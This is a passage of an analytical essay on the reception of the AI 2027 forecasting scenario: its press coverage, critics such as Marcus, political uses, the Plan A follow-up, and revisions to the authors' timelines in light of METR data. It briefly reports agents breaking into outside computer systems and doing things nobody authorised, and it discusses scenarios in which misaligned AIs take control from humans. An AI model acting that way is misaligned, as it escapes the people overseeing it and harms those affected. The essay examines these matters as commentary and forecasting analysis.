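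METR had found that the horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of the horizon at 50%, so the 16 hours becomes roughly three. If that horizon doubled every 89 days from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos, it would reach the supplement's thresholds in autumn 2027 (Jurkovic's 250 hours) and spring 2029 (Lifland's 20,000 hours). If it doubled every 4.2 months, it would reach them in mid-2028 and mid-2030. The dates could be earlier, since 16 hours is a minimum. But on a steady trend, the superhuman coder would arrive later than in the story by either man's threshold. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) similarly estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

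The story's date therefore still depended on acceleration, and METR's tests could no longer show whether it was happening. Lifland expected acceleration to become substantial at horizons of weeks or months, far beyond the longest tasks in the tests. The fast growth up to 2026 doesn't show whether growth was accelerating, because a constant doubling time of three or four months would explain it equally well.

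### How much of this reached newspaper readers

Very little of the argument over the calculations reached the general press. Douthat's interview and the columns by Roose, Piper and Zuckerman all came out before titotal's critique. Wong wrote two months after the critique but didn't discuss the forecast. The Week left out Marcus's comments on the supplement, and Inference Magazine dealt mainly with the numbers for the period after the superhuman coder arrives.

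The most useful facts for a newspaper reader were the forecasters' overall medians for the first milestone, which were 2028, 2030 and 2033. A columnist could have printed them in one sentence, without any mathematics. Kokotajlo has said that he told Roose about the difference between his most likely year and his median. If so, both Roose and Kokotajlo chose the simpler version that appeared in the *Times*.

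## Did the attention help or harm the authors' purpose?

In their introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they hoped AI 2027 would start "a broad conversation" about where AI was heading and "how to steer toward positive futures". It did start a conversation, but it is harder to tell whether it led anyone to act on that second aim, because a reader can take a story about a disastrous race as a reason for their own side to move faster. Some critics thought people in power would read it that way, and one cited a remark by the US Vice President.

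### JD Vance in Rome

Douthat interviewed JD Vance for the New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), which came out on 21 May, six days after his episode with Kokotajlo. Douthat called Vance a point person for the administration on AI and asked how likely an economic revolution was while Vance was in office. He mentioned that his last guest had been "making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom".

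Vance expected work to change fairly slowly. He said that cash machines hadn't put bank tellers out of their jobs, and he thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, bank accounts no longer being secure for anyone, and AI disrupting communications in space. "So yeah, I'm worried about this stuff," he said, and added that he had read the paper by Douthat's last guest but hadn't listened to the podcast.

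A small nonprofit's story had apparently reached the Vice President within seven weeks, but he didn't say what he thought of it, and his view of jobs was nearly the opposite of the scenario's. Others soon read more into his remark. A popular video about AI 2027 plays Vance's words as proof that politicians had listened, although "this stuff" meant the chatbots, bank accounts and satellites he had just listed. Marcus wrote that Vance "claims to have read it". By the following summer, Axios' *First look* (2026) stated as fact that Vance had read it.

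Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. He added that the American government wasn't equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, but that the Church was, and he hoped Pope Leo would provide it. This was a surprising answer from an official responsible for AI policy. A pope could urge both governments to stop, but he couldn't check whether either had.

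AI 2027 answers Vance's question in its slowdown ending, where America comes out ahead even though China never pauses. Douthat didn't ask Vance about that ending. Vance might reasonably have found it unconvincing, since it relies on OpenBrain having far more computing power than its Chinese rival and on two AIs striking a convenient bargain.

### Was it an advertisement for the companies?

Marcus, who complained that the United States had passed almost no laws on the risks of AI, argued that AI 2027 was probably speeding up the race its authors wanted to slow. He said OpenAI and Anthropic want investors to believe that AGI is near, so outsiders who vividly describe it as near are in effect marketing for them. He also thought such stories encouraged short-term policies, such as planning around export controls, over research into safer kinds of AI.

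AI 2027 could attract investors even though it depicts human extinction, because they can accept its prediction that AI will soon do the work of the best programmers and dismiss the extinction as science fiction. That makes Marcus's mechanism plausible, but he doesn't name any investor or official who reacted this way. Investors could also get the same prediction directly from the companies. As AI 2027's introduction notes, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that AGI would arrive within five years.

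Kokotajlo and colleagues expected some readers to call the scenario hype, and wrote in the PDF edition that they had "no desire to hype AI ourselves". This doesn't answer Marcus, who had already granted that their motives were good and was objecting to the effects.

The essay *AGI: Probably Not 2027*, by a critic who writes as SE Gyges, called AI 2027 "OpenAI's Investor Pitch". The essay said OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges argued that a company in that position would probably fail unless something like AI 2027 came true. Gyges thought the authors probably meant well. But most of their shaky assumptions, Gyges argued, would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if true, and a former employee could have absorbed them there without noticing. When a reader objected that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, Gyges replied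 that his departure showed one serious disagreement with the company but didn't show that he had dropped its other assumptions.

That is a good reason to check the assumptions, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, since a company can bet its future on something that turns out to be true. Gyges made a stronger point about the slowdown ending. Even in this hopeful version, the President does OpenBrain, the leading company, an enormous favour by transferring rival companies' computing power to it. The authors had said they rejected many of the decisions in both endings, but they didn't mark this one as a mistake within the story.

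### Did it encourage a race with China?

Marcus also thought that a plot built on conflict between America and China would feed the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who would then give more money and power to the companies racing fastest. He complained that the authors never considered cooperation with China. In 2017 he had proposed a global research effort on AI safety, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

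Gyges believed readers had already taken AI 2027 as a warning about China instead of unsafe AI, and cited Vance's answer on the pause as the example. In the story, China's AI is always misaligned and only America's ever turns out well. Gyges argued that this makes AI safety and American victory look like the same goal.

Vance's answer is weak evidence for this, because Douthat had brought up the arms race in his question. In an online discussion of the essay, one participant pointed out that Washington had been preoccupied with competing against China for more than a decade and tended to see any new technology in those terms. The participant thought it an "immensely positive outcome" that the Vice President hadn't dismissed a pause outright. Gyges answered that if politicians have to choose between pausing and beating China, the pause loses "100 times out of 100". Neither could know what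 Vance would have said if he hadn't read AI 2027.

The authors' best defence is the race ending, in which Chinese and Americans die alike. Another participant noted that China doesn't pause in either ending, so the outcome depends on the American committee. On this reading, AI 2027 gives a reason to pause even if China won't, because China wouldn't benefit from an AI it can't control.

But a hawk could like AI 2027 without misreading it. In the slowdown ending, America can pause because it is ahead, and the President takes drastic steps to keep it there. A reader could reasonably conclude that America should widen its lead now, by getting more chips for itself and denying them to China, so that it has time to work on safety later. The race ending shows the danger of not slowing down at the critical moment, but gives no reason to avoid racing before then.

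### Who has used it?

At least one legislator has cited AI 2027 by name. On 22 January 2026, Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asked how the British government was preparing for rapid advances in AI. He referred to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027", according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also asked about work with other countries, and whether members could coordinate better in a year when the House had no specialist AI committee. The minister, Lord Leong, described the AI Security Institute's existing work and didn't mention the scenario. Pitkeathley used AI 2027 to argue for preparation, without calling for a race or a halt.

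Other members of the Lords asked for much more that month. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international ban. According to Hansard (2026), he cited the head of MI5, Nobel Prize winners, the chief executive of Anthropic and the film *Ex Machina*, and thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare his speech. Hansard also records Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanking the group when he opened a debate on an international moratorium three weeks later. Since both men credited ControlAI with helping them, their speeches are weak evidence that AI 2027 contributed to the alarm.

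The same caution applies to Congress. In June 2025, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness there that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz also found the discussion unusual, writing in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that it was partly about real AGI issues. The timing is consistent with AI 2027 having had an effect, but Representative Jill Tokuda, who called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, credited a witness's testimony with making this clear. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until it was known to be safe. Members therefore raised safety concerns even at a hearing about China, although Marcus and Gyges had feared that rivalry would crowd out such concerns.

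Advocates used the scenario more directly. In April 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* called it "a timeline we need to take seriously". But Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded that organisation, so its support is weak evidence that AI 2027 persuaded outsiders.

By July 2026, Axios was describing the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. Mowshowitz wrote that month, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months before. Mythos, a real system that officials had to deal with, is a more likely cause of the change than AI 2027, a story some of them may have read a year earlier. AI 2027 might have helped them see sooner why Mythos mattered, but that would be very hard to prove without their testimony.

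### From prediction to recommendation

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligent AI from 2030 to 2040. According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, the authors include Brendan Halstead, Ryan Greenblatt and four of the five people who wrote AI 2027. Alexander, the fifth, wrote less this time and stayed off the list, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

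Zvi Mowshowitz recalled a strong criticism of AI 2027, that it presented two scenarios but no practical path forward. He compared its slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Plan A offers such a path. It also addresses Marcus's complaint about China, because it depends on a joint system for regulating AI.

Alexander explained the system on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to hold even if each side tries to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by finding data centres too large to hide. They then move the chips to licensed sites, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

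The plan assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason for delaying superintelligence by about ten years instead of fifty. Alexander's other two reasons are that arms agreements tend to break down and that, as chips and algorithms improve, someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on hardware too small to find.

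This is a better answer to Vance than anything in AI 2027, because inspectors could check whether China had paused. It relies on monitoring technology that would take a year or two to get ready, and on unusually wise American leaders. Alexander admits the authors simply assumed that wisdom, while trying to make every other country behave realistically.

The group also described alternatives. In Plan B, America sabotages its rivals to buy time, and in Plan D it races to superintelligence. In Plan C, America uses up its lead by slowing down, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes as roughly the AI 2027 scenario with more awareness. So when the authors did recommend something, they preferred a deal with China to the course AI 2027 had followed. This supports their claim in 2025 that the scenario was not a recommendation.

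Plan A got a mixed reception. Axios summed it up as "slow everything down". Mowshowitz thought this was accurate but easy to misunderstand, since the plan still has superintelligence arriving by 2040 after years of explosive economic growth. He collected many other reactions. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the plan so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. He described a chasm between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. Charlie Bullock, who liked the piece, joked that he wanted to start his next draft bill with a novella set in Victorian London. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised the plan's openness. Nate Soares called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work and hoped that attempting it would convince world leaders to shut down AI development completely.

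Richard Ngo, who had helped the group critique its drafts, challenged the emphasis on a race with China and suggested removing the dates. Larsen replied that people in Washington already think and talk about AI as a race. Mowshowitz had always hated that way of talking, but he agreed that a plan that ignored the mistrust between the US and China would persuade nobody. Ngo also found it hard to tell which events in the story were goals and which were there for realism.

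In a comment under the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader, Tóth Csaba, objected that the plan assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. He thought most politicians saw AI and China as two separate issues. He also asked why a government that really believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies when it could take them over. Kokotajlo didn't claim that politicians were ready for the plan, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

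## How did writers treat the scenario as its dates moved and events arrived?

By the time Plan A came out in July 2026, the AI 2027 team had moved their published dates first later and then earlier, and they moved them earlier twice more before the end of the year. Journalists could easily misreport these changes because the forecasts belonged to several people and concerned different milestones. The 2025 story centered on the superhuman coder, but in 2026 the team mostly forecast other milestones. One was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another was the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.

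| Stated in | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The story | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Most likely year 2027, median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| May 2025 | Kokotajlo, to Douthat | The scenario in general | "More like 2028" |
| November 2025 | Note on the website | AGI | Most likely year 2027, medians "somewhat longer" |
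| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | Median January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median January 2030 |
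| 10 November 2026 | All who signed the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| 27 November 2026 | Kokotajlo, to Patel | Full automation of AI research | "Slightly more likely than not" in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave the January and April medians. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder came about two years closer between January and August and was never in the 2030s. Lifland's stayed roughly two years later than his. Both men were very uncertain. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

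Scott Alexander expected AGI later than any of his co-authors on the scenario did, so a newspaper that wrote about "the authors' date" was choosing one of several. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

### The January headlines

At the end of December 2025 the team published a new model with longer forecasts, and in January the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner* reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story opens with Kokotajlo rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". Readers learn only much further down that the new forecast doesn't estimate when AI may destroy humanity, so the headline announced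 a delay to an event that the forecasters hadn't dated.

The inference is defensible, because if coding takes longer to automate, everything that follows in the story should come later too, including the killing in mid-2030. But the killing happens in only one of the two endings, and the authors had never published a median date for it.

The body of the article is more careful than its headline. It explains that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quotes Kokotajlo saying that these were longer than 2027 at publication and "now they are a bit longer still". But it then makes a misleading comparison between the old most likely year, 2027, and new estimates in the "early 2030s", which fits Lifland's median but not Kokotajlo's. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo's estimate had moved from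 2028 to what he called "around 2030". His estimate did move by about two years, but the *Guardian*'s comparison makes the change look larger.

The news in the *Guardian* story was a changed forecast about programmers at an AI company, but the outside experts mostly discussed something else. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said people were starting to realise how much inertia in the real world would delay "complete societal change". That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption, but it doesn't explain why anyone would change a forecast about programmers.

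The Independent called the scenario a "doom timeline". Its headline took its alarming words from Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford who doesn't accept the scenario's dates. Barez had said that AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe, but the headline left out that condition.

The story became less accurate as other outlets rewrote it. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) describes Kokotajlo as a "leading AI doomsayer" who was "backpedaling", although the same article says he had consistently presented AI 2027 as one possible future and not a prophecy. It says 2027 had been only "a central estimate", but the authors' central estimates were later. It also quotes the same three experts as the *Guardian*, making the same points in the same order but in different words. Murray's inertia "in the real world", for example, becomes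 inertia in "institutions, infrastructure, politics". Unless eWeek interviewed all three again, it paraphrased them and presented the paraphrases as direct quotations.

Three European outlets that credited the *Guardian* wrote blunter headlines. tportal, in Croatian, ran *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse postponed?") and wrote that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027, then changed his mind and moved the deadline. Bulgaria's Dnes.bg ran *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed"). Romania's Antena 3 ran *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The Romanian article also misdates the killing to the mid-2030s instead of mid-2030, the same mistake Zuckerman had made in *Prospect*.

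All three articles, each in a different language, kept the *Guardian*'s caveat that 2027 was only the most likely date, but none put it in the headline. They treat the date as a deadline, though none says outright that a prophecy had failed. This makes a man who postpones the apocalypse sound like a preacher whose predicted day has passed, even when he has only changed an estimate in a year that isn't over.

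In February the newsletter writer Twyman told his subscribers in *The Approach of the 2030s* that Kokotajlo had extended his forecast to the 2030s, and added, "It is all confusing to me as a layperson." The note that the authors had put on their website in November did help some journalists. *KI-Superintelligenz*, in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, correctly relayed its explanation that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that the median forecasts were later. The article treated the scenario as a warning from inside the industry and didn't ask whether it was coming true.

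### When the dates came back

Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their forecasts on 2 April 2026, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They cited METR's revised measurements of time horizons, new models that had continued the fast trend, and their own new estimates that the horizon was doubling every four months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland) instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also brought his date closer by reducing the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. This was more a judgement than a measurement, and he made it because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

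His median moved earlier by almost a year and a half, nearly as much as the lengthening that had made news in January, but the change doesn't seem to have drawn a comparable run of headlines. Part of the reason may be that a postponed doomsday is good news that readers can understand without background, whereas a median returning to 2028 makes sense only to those who know what it was before. The scenario's front page, on Kokotajlo and colleagues' site, was also out of date. In September 2026 its note still sent readers who wanted the "latest forecasts" to the ones from January, so a journalist who checked there would have found the longer dates.

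The clearest case of the lag is *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), a column for business readers on the American site Observer (not the British Sunday paper). It looked back at the scenario a year on. The column came out in April and uses METR data from that month, but it says the scenario's authors had pushed the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January medians, which were for automated coding, not AGI.

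Observer judged the scenario partly accurate. It said that agents for research and coding had made enormous leaps, while consumer agents had done badly. Its examples of the latter were Perplexity's and OpenAI's web browsers with built-in agents, and OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which Walmart had tried with underwhelming results. Walmart did better with a chatbot inside its own app, which about half the app's users had tried. The column also found the scenario's self-improving loop, in which coding agents speed up the research that produces better coding agents, "now structurally visible". Its evidence was a statement by the head of Anthropic's coding product that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. He sells that product, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

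In August, the team based one of its new methods on that second quantity. The method starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers, which Kokotajlo put at 2, meaning that they work twice as fast. The team subtracted one to get the gain, assumed that the gain doubles every five months, and calculated when the speed-up would reach 20, the level he thought an automated coder would provide. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he combined this method with others.

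Estimates of the present speed-up from AI varied widely. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because programmers who liked working with AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, reported an average of 4. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, raising the present speed-up from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast for the automated coder from May 2029 to September 2027.

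### The authors mark their own work

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their AI 2027 predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The combined pace was about 0.65. In July they added that newer data suggested about 0.75, and in August they put it between 0.7 and 0.9.

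| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June | OpenAI, in October |
| Time horizons at 80% success | 1.04 times the pace of the team's model, 0.66 times that of their published graph |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Behind |

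The scenario's worst miss was on the coding test. The best score was 72% when the scenario was written, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Flaws in the test may explain part of the miss, because OpenAI found in an audit published the same month that the grading rejected correct answers on many of the problems models kept failing.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and they could have calculated the score in several ways. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by subject, would have given 0.75 at the time, with a median of 0.84. They thought that method was worse and led with the lower, grouped figure, which counts in their favour. They also put every prediction in a public spreadsheet. They were more generous with the predictions that had no numbers, most of which they judged to be on pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted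 that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't think this had happened much, but counted "the spirit of the prediction" as correct because people were leaving agents to work more independently.

In the scenario, the takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more realistic because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

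The score is respectable, and it fits a wider comparison that Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, made in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He included himself among those who had underestimated it. Todd isn't neutral, since his organisation made the popular video of AI 2027, but his rule of thumb for company leaders also works for the scenario. He suggested reading "in six months" as six to 18 months, and at a pace of 0.75, progress predicted to take six months takes eight, which is within that range.

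None of this tests the claim that separated AI 2027 from the views of Roose and Marcus, that AI would soon speed up AI research itself. For 2025, the scenario mostly extended existing trends, and many people who extended the same trends never expected an intelligence explosion. In February, its authors found that the speedup in AI research was one of the measures on which reality lagged the scenario.

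### Did AI research speed up?

AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in the summer of 2026, and in September Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia didn't, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both developments recall the scenario, but in the story the leading company never asks for a slowdown.

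Commentators returned to the scenario's dates because of measurements Anthropic published in September. The company reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it had used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A sceptic could fairly have concluded that AI was doing a good deal of the work without making overall progress much faster.

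On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought AI was now responsible for most of the acceleration. The earlier figures had left out Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a recent document on one of Anthropic's public models implied about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised this to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Outsiders who looked only at public models could still argue that nothing had changed since the spring.

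METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", the kind that AI learns most easily. Most of the help came from people using AI as an assistant, and AI made few contributions entirely by itself. METR found no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

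Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. He said publishing the details would help others go faster. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to read the full version and backed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Piper had written Vox's 2025 column on the scenario.

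Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, in what might be the largest offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Marcus had warned that outsiders who describe AGI as close are in effect marketing for the companies. METR, however, takes no payment from the companies and had been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that staff surveys are a poor guide, because of small samples, leading questions and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. The same caution applies to the most startling number in the November coverage, that employees using the best internal model felt about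 12 times as productive.

Five days later the AI 2027 team responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They calculated that if METR was right, AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. In February this measure had been among those behind the scenario.

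The post is mostly about how wrong the team had been, though "after all" sounds like a claim of vindication. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. He had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029, and now everyone who signed the post thought it would probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors. The biggest single reason Kokotajlo's median moved into 2027 was one report about one company, so the next report could move it back.

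Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He wrote that the current pace was "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". But in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He thought any plan should also work if superintelligence takes longer.

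### Checking Marcus and Roose

Events have since tested several predictions Marcus made in May 2025, with mixed results. He saw only a small chance of "reliable AI agents that truly advance AI research" by the end of that year, and he was probably right. METR found that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and one calculation in the November update assumes a speed-up from AI of only 1.2 as late as May 2026.

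Marcus also thought that systems like Agent-1 would most likely stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. That prediction was badly wrong, at least for coding. Customers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, more than they would pay for a demo. Marcus could still point to his remark that none of his readers would trust an agent to act for them without monitoring. The summer's break-ins support him on that, and they also support Kokotajlo, because agents that do things nobody authorised are both unreliable and dangerous.

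Marcus wrote that it would be "astounding" if agents were contributing fundamentally new ideas to AI by the end of 2025. His judgement still held almost a year after that date, when McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

The argument Marcus used to connect these predictions has held up worst. He said that errors in such a forecast accumulate, so that if great research agents didn't arrive by the end of 2025, everything after them would move back. They did arrive late, but if METR's estimate is roughly right, the later stage of the scenario is now on or ahead of schedule. A delay at one step pushes back the rest only if the later steps take as long as planned, and nobody knew how long they would take. His largest claim was that the scenario underestimates the time available "by years if not decades". An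 error of decades looks less likely than it did in 2025, though nobody can yet rule out an error of years.

Roose's remark that AI could barely order a burrito described April 2025, so later progress can't refute it. It was still a fairly good guide to what came next, as were the equally clumsy assistants in AI 2027. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the announcement showed it booking a trip, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that such products struggled to find users. This weakness turned out to have little bearing on whether AI could speed up research, because a company can use an excellent coding agent internally whether or not the public trusts one to order food.

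His real doubts were about bottlenecks, and about whether skill at coding would lead to the other skills that research needs. METR's report weakens the doubt about bottlenecks, though its findings are uncertain and Anthropic redacted parts of it. The doubt about other skills is still open, because doubling the pace of research by helping human researchers doesn't show that an AI can choose the experiments without them.

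### Kokotajlo and Erdil on Patel's podcast

On 27 November 2026, nineteen months after AI 2027 was published, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo again, this time with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel had hosted Kokotajlo and Alexander at the scenario's launch and knew it well, but he still began by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him at once. He thought that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, humans would probably lose control and misaligned AIs would be "running the show", but he didn't think that everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years.

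Kokotajlo said that the full automation of AI research seemed close, perhaps in 2027, 2028 or 2029, with 2027 slightly more likely than not. He expected a great acceleration after that, though with some uncertainty. Patel's written introduction summarizes this as "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year". The team's November post makes that a possible reading of his view, but the summary is firmer than the answer he gave when Patel asked. If automation in 2027 has a 55% chance, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year in 60% of those cases (a figure used only for illustration), the chance of superintelligence in 2027 is 33%.

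Erdil disagreed mainly about what happens once AI does the research. Kokotajlo expects AIs with a fixed stock of chips and data to keep finding much better ways to use them, so that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thought the evidence didn't justify much confidence in this and put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. Although he was the sceptic in the conversation, that estimate would have placed him well outside what most newspaper columnists were prepared to believe in April 2025. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. He isn't a neutral host either, and in an essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.
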